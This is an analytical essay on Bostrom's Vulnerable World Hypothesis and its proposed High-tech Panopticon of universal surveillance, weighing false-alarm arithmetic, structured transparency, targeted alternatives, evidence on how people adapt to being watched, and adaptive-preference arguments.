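He calls the people who would use such a technology the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. Some would act out of hatred or delusion, and others to see what would happen. The threat of punishment does not stop someone who is willing to die, and catching them after they act would be too late to prevent the catastrophe.

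Bostrom estimates that persuading half of the potential attackers to change their minds would reduce the risk of devastation by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a given technology would require. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people would use a new weapon, and that the number needed to devastate civilisation is between one and 10,000, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Devastation is then certain if all 10,000 are at large, and still about 92% likely if 5,000 are.

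By the same calculation, a surveillance system that stopped 99.9% of the 10,000 would still leave ten people and a 25% chance of devastation. Bostrom therefore asks for "preventive policing" that stops attacks with extremely high reliability while they are still being prepared.

### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what monitoring everyone might look like, Bostrom describes a system he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues.

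If something looks suspicious, the system sends the feed to a "freedom officer" in a large monitoring station. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag to ask for an explanation or a better view, or can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. The police may arrest a wearer who carries on after repeated warnings. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. Encrypting messages would not hide them from the system, because the tag captures whatever its wearer types or reads on a screen.

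The system also has privacy protections. Software blurs intimate body parts, and can hide faces and name tags until investigators need them. AI and human supervisors monitor the officers to prevent abuse. In one variant, 100 randomly chosen citizens watch the anonymised footage, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation. In another, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" have to wear tags. Bostrom gave the system Orwellian names to remind readers how else a government could use it.

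He does not estimate what the system would cost. He says that if the price fell to around US$140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world GDP. At that price, monitoring eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year. He adds that the system would then plausibly pay for itself, because it would also help with ordinary law enforcement and could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime.

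This saving is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. He says the hypothesis supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly disapproves of. Murder would qualify, but using drugs or joining an illegal protest might not. A government that already had the system could extend it to such offences at little extra cost.

The officers would also spend nearly all their time looking at innocent people. If the AI flagged all 10,000 plotters once a year, and flagged everyone else once a year by mistake, officers would receive about 22 million alerts a day, of which one in 800,000 would be genuine. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them would take about 230,000 officers working eight-hour shifts every day. The world could afford that many officers, but each would see a real plot about once in 35 years and might well miss it.

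### Bostrom's own position

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as one reason in favour of comprehensive surveillance, and says the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He gives "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments, and leaves out most of the arguments against surveillance because he considers them well known. In a TED conversation from the same year, transcribed by Amara, he stressed the "huge downsides" and "massive risks" of mass surveillance. He therefore does not recommend the Panopticon, but he does claim that the world would need ubiquitous surveillance to have a general defence against technologies that make mass murder easy.

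The paper acknowledges that despots could use the system to protect themselves from rebellion, and that an intolerant majority could impose its views on people who now find refuge in anonymity. It adds that people who believe everything they do is on the record might become "more guarded and blandly conventional", for fear of an outrage mob or a permanent stain on their CV. This chilling effect would come from fear of other people as much as fear of the state.

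Bostrom does not say in the paper whether people would get used to the system. He was talking about realistic fake videos when he told UnHerd in a 2023 interview that "in principle a society could adjust to it", and he went on to list mass surveillance among the other changes that would arrive at the same time. The Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom on surveillance and transparency* introduces a video in which he discusses the "normalising gaze" of surveillance. That phrase usually refers to the pressure people feel to behave like everyone else when they are watched, which is closer to his worry about conformity than to a prediction that the worry would pass.

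### Gradual drift, sudden crisis and standby

Bostrom thinks that a society could drift into total surveillance without any great shock. Collecting and analysing information keeps getting easier, and people may find it convenient to allow it. Businesses want the information to target advertising, the public wants it used to prevent child abuse and terrorism, and authoritarian governments want it to suppress opposition. Eventually, total surveillance might be only a small further step.

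Some of this monitoring is already happening. The Stasi needed tens of thousands of employees and even more informers to watch a population, but AI greatly reduces the cost and labour, according to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026). The paper reports that police departments across the United States have worked with private companies to use software that predicts crime.

The software that scans American pupils' accounts already works somewhat like a small Panopticon. Schools have used it for ordinary discipline as well as safety, and officials in Henan similarly used health codes against bank customers.

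People may let such systems spread without approving of them. *Informing research priorities for distributed acoustic sensing* (2026) reports on a citizens' panel about a technology that can turn fibre-optic cables into vibration sensors. Many panellists linked it to expanding state surveillance, and one said, "we have no privacy and this is making it 100% worse". Others saw ways to make vulnerable people safer. Alongside the panel's anxiety, the researchers noticed some fatigue with the whole subject of state surveillance. That looks more like resignation than comfort, though panellists often confused what the technology can do now with what it might do later. Resignation would be enough for surveillance to expand gradually, because nobody has to vote for the finished system.

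A crisis could produce the same system much faster. Bostrom expects that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, and would see a High-tech Panopticon as overwhelmingly urgent. But some dangers may give no such warning. If a blogger explained how to turn a new laboratory result into a weapon, governments might have only days or hours to respond, while a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build.

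Bostrom therefore considers having the state build a system for intrusive surveillance in advance but at first use it far less than it could. He quotes Julian Sanchez's objection to a similar idea, in which every home has a compulsory camera that the state may activate only with a warrant. Sanchez argues that even if officials obeyed the law for years, the cameras would be hard to remove and would tempt any later government that wanted to misuse them. Bostrom accepts that this "turnkey totalitarianism" is a risk, but replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic, and that some additional risk of tyranny might be worth accepting anyway.

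Keeping cameras on standby might protect people's legal rights more than their peace of mind. The Finnish couple who suddenly remembered the camera pointing at their sofa could not tell whether it was filming, and everyone would have the same uncertainty about a camera on standby.

### Doubts about the premises

The case for monitoring everyone depends on the claim that some possible technology would make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are now. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, describes the opposite view, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that technology is extremely unlikely to do this. Nielsen implicitly believed this view for most of his life but now takes the vulnerable world hypothesis seriously. He points out that nobody can test either view in the usual way, because both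 concern all the technologies that people could ever invent.

One of Nielsen's examples suggests that the absence of past disasters is weak evidence for a friendly world. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. The inhabitants would never have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers most flames. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so anyone who understood the chemistry could set the planet's surface alight with a little oxygen and a strong spark. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations for this example.

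Sceptics can also point out that few people want to destroy civilisation, and that those who do may not be very competent. Bostrom notes that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. These groups had the motive, but neither caused devastation on the scale Bostrom describes, which suggests that mass destruction is still hard.

Better defences might keep catastrophic attacks difficult. Nielsen observes that fire is much less dangerous where people have fire-resistant materials and fire brigades. Vaccines and air filters could similarly make a terrible pathogen manageable. This objection only partly answers Bostrom, because a technology that ordinary defences can handle is not a black ball by his definition. The disagreement is about how likely it is that an attack will be easy and defence against it very hard, and the urn metaphor provides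 no evidence on that.

Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to the metaphor of drawing inventions from an urn, because each invention depends on earlier ones and so does not appear at random. He proposes mapping the space of possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in strategy games, so that researchers can identify the catastrophic ones (the "black balls") and avoid developing them. This would address the danger at its source without monitoring anyone.

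A good map of catastrophic technologies would also help anyone who wanted to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom warns that assessing risks can itself spread dangerous knowledge. Nielsen gives an example in which even a hint was enough. The nuclear weapons designer Ted Taylor told an interviewer that there was a very simple way to make a crude bomb, but refused to describe it in full. A physicist who read the interview then worked out the design. Building the bomb would still require plutonium, which is hard to obtain.

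### Misuse and permanent control

Surveillance meant to prevent a catastrophe could cause another, possibly worse one, even if the original danger is real. Bostrom told UnHerd that governments have long been able to collect people's messages but could assign analysts to read only a few people's. AI could estimate every citizen's political opinions at once, and a sufficiently powerful regime might use this to make itself impossible to overthrow. He considers a permanent surveillance state a possible existential catastrophe, in the same category as human extinction.

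The system would also have to cover every country, since a single unwatched laboratory could start a pandemic that kills billions. Bostrom says that in such a world, a state that refused to monitor its citizens because its constitution protected their privacy would be like a failed state that shelters terrorists, and other states would have grounds for complaint. He thinks effective global governance would help where governments were reluctant to set up the monitoring. If every state took part, people who found the surveillance unbearable could not escape it by moving abroad, and a world government that fell into the wrong hands would face no outside rival.

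Ćirković adds that surveillance might create the people it is meant to stop. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death in the Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which more surveillance brings creeping totalitarianism, which radicalises more people, which seems to justify more surveillance. He recommends deradicalisation and resistance to totalitarian movements instead.

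A novel is poor evidence that surveillance makes people dangerous, and the studies of East Germany disagree about whether it pushed people towards political extremes. Bostrom argues that halving the number of dangerous people through persuasion would barely reduce the risk. If so, doubling the number should barely increase it, at least as long as the destructive technology is easy to use. Still, surveillance may drive some people to violence who would not otherwise turn to it, and some of them could get jobs as freedom officers. Ćirković himself accepts that something like the Panopticon could be necessary in an unlucky world.

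### Narrower measures

Governments could monitor only the few places where a catastrophe might begin. Bostrom suggests starting with such measures, particularly in biotechnology. Laboratories could do background checks on staff, regulators could track key materials and equipment, and suppliers could be required to know their customers. He also suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not own synthesis machines. In the TED conversation, he imagined four or five such places worldwide. Scientists would send them digital blueprints and receive the DNA.

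This would let regulators check a few companies' orders without monitoring individual scientists. The same approach could work for dangerous AI systems as long as building them takes large numbers of specialised chips, because inspectors could monitor chip factories and data centres.

Bostrom replies that these measures cover only some dangers, and perhaps only for a while. Controlling materials does not help if the weapon needs only glass, metal and a battery. Existing controls also have gaps. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the United States tightened its vetting of people who work with dangerous pathogens, but other countries may have laxer rules. The rules also focus on samples of microbes, although information is increasingly the greater concern.

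Bostrom is right that choke points can't provide general protection, but they don't have to stop every conceivable technology to be a better choice than the Panopticon now. A new technology is often hard to use at first, and Bostrom notes that for several years only specialists in a certain type of laboratory might be able to misuse it. Screening those specialists would buy time to develop vaccines or other defences. It would also place the burden of being watched on thousands of people who chose their profession, instead of billions who made no such choice.

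### Letting a system answer only approved questions

If some wide surveillance proved necessary, it might not have to reveal much. Structured transparency uses technical and institutional design to let people get answers only to approved questions about data. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) defines it by who should be able to know what, when, and what they may do with the knowledge. A bomb-sniffing dog, for example, can show that a bag is safe without revealing its contents. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) explains that the goal is to make information flow appropriately, not simply to restrict access to it.

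Consider three bank robberies, each near a phone mast that logged 10,000 phones that day. Only one phone appears on all three lists. If the police simply demand the lists, they learn where nearly 30,000 innocent people were. Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford developed a way to find the phones on every list while the rest stay private. In simplified form, such a method works like this:

1. Three independent agencies each hold a secret key.
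2. Each list goes to all three agencies in turn, and each agency scrambles every number with its own key. The order makes no difference, so a phone that is on all three lists ends up as the same code on each.
3. The agencies compare the codes and together unscramble only the one that appears three times.

Trask and colleagues divide structured transparency into five components. In this example, input privacy lets the agencies process the numbers without reading them, and output privacy keeps anyone from using the answer to identify the other phones. Input verification would confirm that the lists came from the phone companies, and output verification would let an auditor check that the agencies ran only the search a judge had approved. Flow governance concerns who can change the rules. Bostrom's version requires permission from several independent parties before the system operates at all.

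Phone numbers are an easy case because two numbers either match or they don't, whereas the Panopticon would have to judge whether someone mixing chemicals is making a weapon or cleaning a drain. Trask and colleagues note that one leading method of computing on encrypted data is slow even for relatively simple tasks. Encryption also cannot correct a wrong judgement.

They also describe three problems that structured transparency can reduce but not always remove. Technology can do little to stop an officer from copying or misusing information after seeing it. Useful information often comes bundled with irrelevant information; surveillance video, for example, shows much more than whether a suspect was there. Anyone appointed to oversee the system becomes another well-informed party who could abuse it.

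Splitting the keys between three agencies protects people only while the agencies remain independent, because a government that controlled all three could run any search it liked. The design also cannot settle which questions a state should be allowed to ask, an issue Trask and colleagues deliberately leave aside. Bostrom adds that flaws may become noticeable only after the system has run normally for a while, and that even a perfect system might lead others to copy it without its safeguards.

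Nielsen is more hopeful, though he calls for extreme hesitation about anything like the Panopticon. He proposes research into "provably beneficial surveillance", which would come with very strong guarantees that it protects liberty while suppressing catastrophic risks. He is encouraged that Apple seems to have done relatively little harm to individuals, even though it knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about most citizens. He also thinks surveillance systems could be much better, because most have had little outside oversight and no effective competition.

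But Apple cannot arrest its customers, and they can buy another phone. Its restraint may depend on those limits, which a compulsory worldwide system would remove. The harm may also be less visible than Nielsen assumes, since people who avoid reading an article because they are being watched are unlikely to complain about it. Most people who wore a freedom tag could not check its cryptography and would have to trust the operator, so those who already distrusted the operator would have little reason to feel less watched.

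## What the cases have in common and what they predict for worldwide monitoring

Nobody has lived with a freedom tag, so any forecast of how people would respond to one has to start from surveillance that differs from it in important ways. The table lists the main cases, including a new one in which Roques, Vidal and colleagues (2025) interviewed students who spent an academic year in a French flat full of sensors.

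| Case | Who watches | Can people leave or hide? | Does punishment follow? | How long | What faded | What persisted | Likeliest kind of adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki homes | Researchers | Yes | No | 6 to 12 months | Some of the concern | New habits | Avoidance |
| French flat | Researchers | Partly | No | 1 academic year | Protective habits, awareness of sensors | Distrust, fear of judgement | Resignation, some habituation |
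| People filmed for research | Researchers | They can refuse | No | Varies | Awareness, discomfort | Unknown | Habituation |
| Readers after Snowden | NSA | Partly | None known | 15 months | Interest in privacy | Fewer views of terrorism articles | Avoidance or resignation |
| Swiss reminder experiment | Companies and states | They can decline to answer | No | 6 weeks | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
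| Hospital badges | Automated system | Hardly | Little sign of it | Up to 3½ years | Part of the extra hand cleaning | The rest of it | Slow habituation or learned safety |
| Chinese phone factory | Managers | They hide methods | Possibly | Years, for some | Unknown | Hiding | Avoidance |
| Dutch teenagers | Parents | They keep secrets | Within the family | 6 months | Feeling of invasion, after more secrecy | Differences between families | Avoidance |
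| China's cameras and health codes | The state | Not in public | For some | Years | Notice of cameras | Doubts about phone tracking | Mixed, with some resignation |
| East Germany | Stasi and informers | Rarely | Yes | Up to 40 years | Some effects, after the early 2000s | Low political interest, probably low trust | Little sign of any |
| Zimbabwe and Uganda | State agents and informers | Partly | Yes, sometimes violent | Years | Little | Fear, self-censorship | Avoidance |

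These cases differ in several ways at once. Most people who faced no punishment had volunteered, and most who were watched longest had reason to fear the watcher. If East Germans adapted less than the French students, the reason could be the informers, the ruined careers or the forty years of surveillance. The hospital badges help a little in separating the effects of duration and punishment, because staff wore them for years and apparently faced little punishment.

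### Forgetting the sensors

People often stop thinking about a camera before they stop behaving differently because of it. The Helsinki residents kept their new habits after their concern levelled off. In the French flat, almost the reverse happened.

Four pairs of students lived in the flat between 2018 and 2022, one pair each year, among more than 70 sensors that recorded movement, interaction and energy use. At first they tried to protect themselves. One left parts of the flat unheated, although she felt a bit cold. Another, whom the paper calls Flo, did the sweeping and washing-up when he didn't feel like it, because leaving it would look bad. Within months they had tired of this. Flo said he had given up acting like a perfect human being, and another resident said that the data would be collected whatever they did. Some residents eventually forgot about the equipment. But in the monthly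 interviews, residents in every year kept raising the same worries that the sensors were everywhere, that somebody might misuse the data, and that the researchers were judging them.

Roques and colleagues call this habituation to surveillance. That seems right for the residents who forgot the sensors, but someone who stops protecting themselves out of tiredness and goes on worrying is resigned rather than habituated. The researchers had turned away applicants who scored high on neuroticism, and the residents paid no rent and could stop the sensors from sending data at any time. Eight such residents are enough to show that protective habits sometimes lapse, but not that most people would relax.

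Effort may explain part of the difference between the two homes. Keeping a flat tidy for strangers is tiring every day, whereas not telling a joke takes no work. Effort isn't the whole explanation, because going out to an internet café takes effort too, and some Helsinki residents did it anyway. They were escaping cameras and microphones, which gave them a stronger motive than a motion sensor would. If effort matters, people wearing freedom tags would stop tidying up for the freedom officers long before they went back to saying things they had learned not to say.

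### Calm that depends on hiding

In the homes, the factory and the Dutch families, people seem to have felt better partly because they had put something out of the watcher's sight. Many people in China say they barely notice street cameras, although nobody can avoid them in a big city. This looks like a counterexample, but most of those people can still get out of the cameras' view at home, and they are much less keen on phone tracking, which follows them inside. The Chinese evidence therefore suggests only that people can live easily with surveillance of part of their lives.

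People who hide from surveillance can still be politically active. Festic and colleagues summarise a survey that questioned 504 people in Hong Kong twice to compare their political activity on Facebook before and after a national security law took effect. The survey found no direct chilling effect on what they expressed. Opponents of the government feared the law more, and this fear led them to manage their privacy more carefully and engage more in politics. Privacy apparently helped these people stay active, so taking it away could silence them even if it made nobody more afraid.

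### Reminders, control and lasting damage

A reminder can revive a reaction that had faded, as it did for the Finnish couple on their sofa. But after Snowden, people lost interest in privacy even as the press kept writing about him. Perhaps a reminder has less effect when it contains nothing new. Festic and colleagues conclude from their experiment that chilling effects are mainly immediate responses to a situation, and that they may build up only for searching. On that view, a yearly reminder would do little harm. But a freedom officer questioning a neighbour would be new each time, so the harm would depend heavily on how often that happened.

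Both a good purpose and some control over the equipment seem to make surveillance easier to bear, but the evidence for control is better. Finnish camera owners used their off switches, and the Chinese factory workers produced more once they had a curtain. The evidence for purpose is mixed. One French resident found it reassuring that researchers had to fill in forms before they could see her data, but another feared that manufacturers might trick them. In the German firms, neither a helpful purpose nor consultation reliably weakened the link between monitoring and stress. The Helsinki household that quit had agreed to take part and knew both the purpose of the surveillance and the people watching.

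The East German evidence of lasting damage to trust is the hardest to apply to worldwide monitoring, because D'Acunto and colleagues did not find such damage and because monitoring by machines doesn't require neighbours to inform on one another.

Surveillance that uses no informers can also do harm that outlasts it. According to UCLA Anderson Review, some hospital units stopped tracking individual staff but kept counting how often anyone used the dispensers. Use still fell to 28.4 times a day per bed, compared with about 35 before the study began. Evidently the unit-wide count did not keep people cleaning their hands once lapses could not be traced to individuals. If monitoring had crowded out the staff's own motives, a world that relied on freedom tags for ordinary good behaviour might find it hard to remove them.

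### Closing the hiding places

The Helsinki homes were bearable mainly because people could go to places without sensors. Under the High-tech Panopticon, wearers of a freedom tag would have no such place. Oulasvirta noted that psychologists have proposed six functions that privacy serves in a home, and that computerised surveillance can disturb all of them. In Helsinki, people could at least look outside the home for some of what privacy provides.

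Flo's winter in the French flat is a small example of what happens when people can't get away from monitoring. He was alone there during a Covid lockdown and said he felt he could see and hear the sensors. He dealt with this by spending a week with his family in the countryside. Two months later he had stopped trying to impress the researchers. Lockdown would strain anyone, so the sensors were not the only cause of his distress, but under a worldwide system he could not have gone somewhere unmonitored.

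However, people might adapt more easily to monitoring they cannot hide from. Hiding may itself keep the worry alive, because someone who plans each day around a camera's blind spot has to think about the camera. Some French residents forgot the sensors only after they had given up protecting themselves. The Panopticon would also blur intimate body parts, which would address one of the strongest complaints in Helsinki. It would not single anyone out, unlike the personal surveillance that Guo and Kostka's participants disliked most.

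So distress need not stay high for life. Many people would probably stop noticing the tag most of the time, some because they got used to it and more because they resigned themselves to it. A minority might never stop noticing it, and a household that wanted to leave, as one did in the Helsinki study, would be unable to. People would also have to do private things while being watched or give them up.

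### Machines as watchers

The experiment with Chinese students suggests that people might mind a tag less than a human watcher, especially if they believed, rightly or wrongly, that no human was observing them, as Raveendhran and Fast (2021) argue. But a tag's recordings could be used against its wearer, and Schlund and Zitek found that people minded algorithms more than human watchers in such cases. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, a study of online crowdworkers by van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), is consistent with that finding. It argues that decontextualisation, the stripping of behaviour from its context, strongly influences how workers respond to algorithmic surveillance.

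The Panopticon combines both kinds of watcher, so a wearer might forget the tag for years and then hear a stranger speak through it.

Most experiments on AI watchers lasted a single session, so they provide little evidence about such long periods. The hospital badges were in use for years, but they recorded one simple action without assessing anyone's intentions. Even so, the staff's reaction grew for so long that a six-month trial of freedom tags could badly mislead its organisers.

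People could also develop learned safety if the operator behaved well. If officers stopped murders, ignored cannabis use and never leaked a recording, people would have good reason to worry a little less each year. Bostrom suggests that better social control could reduce the need for harsh punishments and encourage forms of social life that a lack of trust now prevents. Parents might let young children cross a city alone, for example.

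People could learn from experience that surveillance is safe only if they heard about any abuses, though, and readers of Chinese state media mostly don't. A good record under one government would also be little evidence of how the next would behave.

### False alarms among eight billion people

The system would sometimes contact innocent people, however careful its operator. A person-day is one day in one person's life, so the world's eight billion people live through eight billion person-days every day. The table shows what different rates of mistaken contact would mean. The last column assumes that each person has 150 acquaintances who would mention being contacted by mistake.

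| Mistaken contacts | Worldwide, per day | Each person, about once in | Among 150 acquaintances, about once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100,000 person-days | 80,000 | 274 years | 22 months |
| 1 per 10,000 person-days | 800,000 | 27 years | 2 months |
| 1 per 1,000 person-days | 8 million | 2.7 years | 1 week |

At the lowest rate, someone who wore a tag for 80 years would have about a one-in-four chance of an officer ever contacting them by mistake. At the highest rate, an officer would contact them by mistake about 29 times.

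Second-hand reminders would be much more common than first-hand ones. In the invented example used earlier for the Swiss experiment, each reminder takes 10 points off a level of 100, and the loss fades over a few weeks. Someone who heard of a new case every 22 months would recover completely in between, but someone who heard of one every week would always be at least 11 points down. Hearing about a friend's five-minute conversation probably has a milder effect than the reminders in the example, and people may react less to such stories over time, so the 11 points should be read as a sign of the risk rather than a forecast.

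At the lowest rate, most people would never meet an officer, but news could still keep the system in their minds. If one mistaken contact in 10,000 went badly wrong, because the police injured someone or an officer exposed an affair, then 80,000 mistaken contacts a day would produce eight scandals a day.

Mistakes also wouldn't be spread evenly, so some people would be contacted far more often than the averages suggest. Farmers who buy fertiliser and teenagers who like chemistry would look suspicious more often than accountants. If 1% of people received half of the mistaken contacts, each of them would hear from an officer about every five and a half years at the lowest rate. At the highest rate, it would be every 20 days, which nobody could be expected to get used to.

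Live facial recognition, which compares passing faces with a list of wanted people, gives some idea of how often current technology produces false alerts. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts in a year from more than three million faces, or about one in 250,000. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports one false alert among 470,000 people in a trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London.

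These rates are low, but they are per face, not per day. A tag that judged its wearer's behaviour once a minute would make 1,440 judgements a day. To keep to one false alarm per 1,000 person-days, it could make only one mistake in 1.44 million judgements, about a sixth of the police cameras' error rate. One false alarm per 100,000 person-days would require an error rate nearly 600 times lower than the cameras'. Mistakes would tend to cluster, which makes the target somewhat easier to meet, but telling whether someone is building a weapon is much harder than matching a face.

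As with the school software, even an accurate system can produce mostly false alerts when its targets are rare. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces and got a single alert, which was wrong. Big Brother Watch campaigns against such surveillance, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on its views. People plotting mass murder would be much rarer than people wanted by the police. An operator who must catch nearly all the plotters would also have to make the system more sensitive, and so accept more false alarms.

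Human officers could filter out most of the software's mistakes before contacting anyone. If the software wrongly flagged each person once a year and officers contacted 1% of those people, they would make about 220,000 contacts a day, or an average of one per person each century. The operator would then have to decide whether to tell the other 99% that an officer had looked at their recording and found nothing. Telling them would let them check how the system treats them, which learned safety requires. It would also remind everyone, once a year, that a stranger had been watching.

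A false alert need not lead to a frightening encounter. The Met reported ten false alerts, and Police Professional's *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* says officers didn't stop four of the people and spoke to the other six for under five minutes. Someone who has a short, polite conversation with an officer may conclude the system is harmless. But eight of the ten people were Black, according to BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The Met called the sample very small and the imbalance statistically insignificant. Ten cases are too few to establish bias, but they may still convince people who already expected it.

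### Universal, standby and targeted systems

A government that feared a catastrophe could run the Panopticon all the time, build it but leave it off, or watch only the places where one might begin. The table compares these options, using a hypothetical group of 100,000 laboratory workers as an example of the third.

| | Universal | Standby | Targeted at laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it watches | Everyone | Nobody until activation, then everyone | Staff, at work |
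| Places to hide | Almost none | None that people can be sure of | Life outside work |
| Mistaken contacts a day, at 1 per 1,000 person-days | 8 million | None, then 8 million | 100 |
| What people could learn from experience | How officers use the recordings | Whether the operator leaves it off | How inspectors treat staff |
| Closest evidence | French flat, Chinese cities | Finnish camera owners, Snowden | Hospitals, factories, offices |

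Keeping the system on standby would spare people contact with officers, but it would also give them little experience to judge it by. Twenty years without apparent use would show that the operator could leave the system off, but not how officers behave when it is on. If a newspaper then revealed that officials had been using it secretly, the reaction could resemble the one after Snowden, except that everyone would be wearing one of the monitoring devices.

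Activation would probably come in a crisis, when the public was frightened and the software had never run at full scale. People might welcome it at first because its purpose would be obvious, but China's health codes suggest that this goodwill can fade. Everyone would also have to start adapting on the same day, whereas a universal system that grew gradually would give them time.

Targeted monitoring reduces the number of people who bear the burden more than it reduces the burden on each person. An inspector would still mistakenly contact each laboratory worker every 2.7 years, and someone in a laboratory of 50 every 20 days. But these workers can change jobs, and the monitoring stops when they go home. Research on monitored workers suggests a small increase in stress, which may well last.

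Hidden shortcuts are the greater danger. The Chinese factory workers who took off their protective gloves put them back on when a customer came, and hiding a shortcut like this would be more dangerous in a laboratory that handles deadly viruses. Inspectors might do better to track materials and orders closely without monitoring working methods, just as engineers could still track the output of the production lines behind the curtain.

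A system can also be narrow because it targets particular people, like Bostrom's variant in which only "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. This would spare nearly everyone else, but it has little in common with monitoring a laboratory, because the people on the list would not have chosen to be there, they would wear the tag at home, and everyone they met could see it. They would be more like the Zimbabwean activists whose partners kept their distance. Bostrom also notes that a government without universal monitoring might lock people up whenever unreliable signs suggested more than a 1% chance that they would try to destroy a city. An innocent person under such suspicion might well prefer a world in which everyone wore a tag.

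## Whether being used to surveillance makes it acceptable

Suppose that thirty years after everyone put on a freedom tag, an accurate survey found that nobody was distressed by it. The cases so far give little reason to expect this, but imagining it separates the harm people feel from any harm they don't. If distress were the only thing wrong with surveillance, the survey would show that the tags had become acceptable.

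### The case that little would be lost

The simplest argument is that well-being is what counts. If people are content and the tags have prevented murders, it is hard to say who is worse off.

There is also no natural amount of privacy to use as a baseline. David Brin's book *The Transparent Society* treats anonymity as a historical anomaly because people used to live in close-knit villages, according to P2P Foundation's *Transparent Society*. Some people still do, such as the Mehinaku of central Brazil. Their families of ten or twelve share huts without internal walls, and villagers can recognise one another's footprints, according to Intercontinental Cry. People born with tags might not miss privacy, just as few city-dwellers today miss having neighbours who know them that closely.

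Openness may also bring benefits. Brin argues in *In Defense of a Transparent Society* that markets, science and democracy work better the more their participants know. He wants the public to watch the authorities in return, so that if police cameras film the street, people can also see inside the police station. He thinks the main danger is that too few people will control the surveillance.

Pressure from other people can also do good. Simon says in *Rethinking Privacy* that almost everyone who thinks about it accepts this, but that American individualism makes such pressure look suspect. A father who would hit his children behind closed doors might not do it if the neighbours could hear.

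### Privacy in a village without walls

The Mehinaku support this case less than they first appear to. According to the publisher's summary of Gregor's *Mehinaku*, they have become "masters of stagecraft" who advertise their good citizenship and hide their affairs and thefts. The psychologist Irwin Altman compared societies that seemed to have the most and the least privacy, and concluded that people everywhere regulate privacy, though in different ways in different cultures.

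The Mehinaku evidence suggests that people can live with few walls if they have other ways to conceal things. A tag that recorded every whisper would take away those ways too. However, affairs and thefts are weak examples of why concealment is worth protecting, and the victims of the thefts might welcome a tag.

Schneier (2008), in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, objects that Brin's argument for mutual disclosure does not address the inherent value of privacy, and that mutual disclosure works best between equals. For example, if an officer and a citizen each see the other smoking cannabis, only the officer can make an arrest.

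A system for preventing mass murder could not be fully open to the public. Anyone who could watch the freedom officers at work could learn what triggers an alert, and footage of someone building a weapon would teach others how to build it. The public would have to rely on inspectors or citizens' panels for much of the monitoring of the officers.

### Sour grapes

People's contentment with surveillance is weaker evidence in its favour if the surveillance produced that contentment. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, illustrates this with the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's indifference can hardly justify keeping the grapes from him, since he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them. Yet a utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would see no loss in withholding them, because the fox no longer wants them.

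The economist Amartya Sen makes a related point about poverty. According to Robeyns in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Sen holds that someone who is hungry, homeless and ill can still be happy if they have learned to want little, and he therefore rejects happiness as the measure of how well a life is going. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum goes further in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), arguing that some existing preferences are a poor basis for social policy, including some that women have held about their own lives.

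Serene Khader, another philosopher whom Robeyns discusses, gives a more exact definition. A preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that do not favour flourishing, and we don't think she would have formed it in better ones.

These accounts can disagree. Suppose Mara kept a diary until she got a tag, and now thinks diaries are self-indulgent. Elster would call this sour grapes if she didn't realise the tag had changed her mind. Khader might see nothing wrong, because people can flourish without diaries. Mara's daughter, born after the tags arrived, never wanted a diary, so she hasn't lost a desire and Elster's account doesn't apply to her. But if she has also never had anyone to confide in, Khader could still say something has gone wrong.

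The argument that new generations won't miss privacy is therefore a better reply to Elster than to Sen, Nussbaum or Khader. But their objection requires an account of what a good life contains. Someone who doubts that privacy belongs in that account will not be persuaded by hearing that Mara's daughter has none.

### Learning, loss and respect

Some people who come to want less have become wiser. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* defends the ancient idea that it can be sensible for people to fit their desires to their circumstances. Elster himself begins his chapter with the prayer for serenity to accept what one cannot change and courage to change what one can. But people who could still repeal a surveillance policy have less reason to accept it serenely than they have to accept old age, which they cannot change.

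One way to tell whether people have learned that they are safe or have stopped valuing privacy is to ask how they would react to news of an abuse. If Mara starts a diary again because no officer has misused one in ten years, that is learned safety, and news of an abuse would stop her. If she has simply lost interest in having private thoughts, the news might not bother her, and her calm would be little evidence of whether the system was safe.

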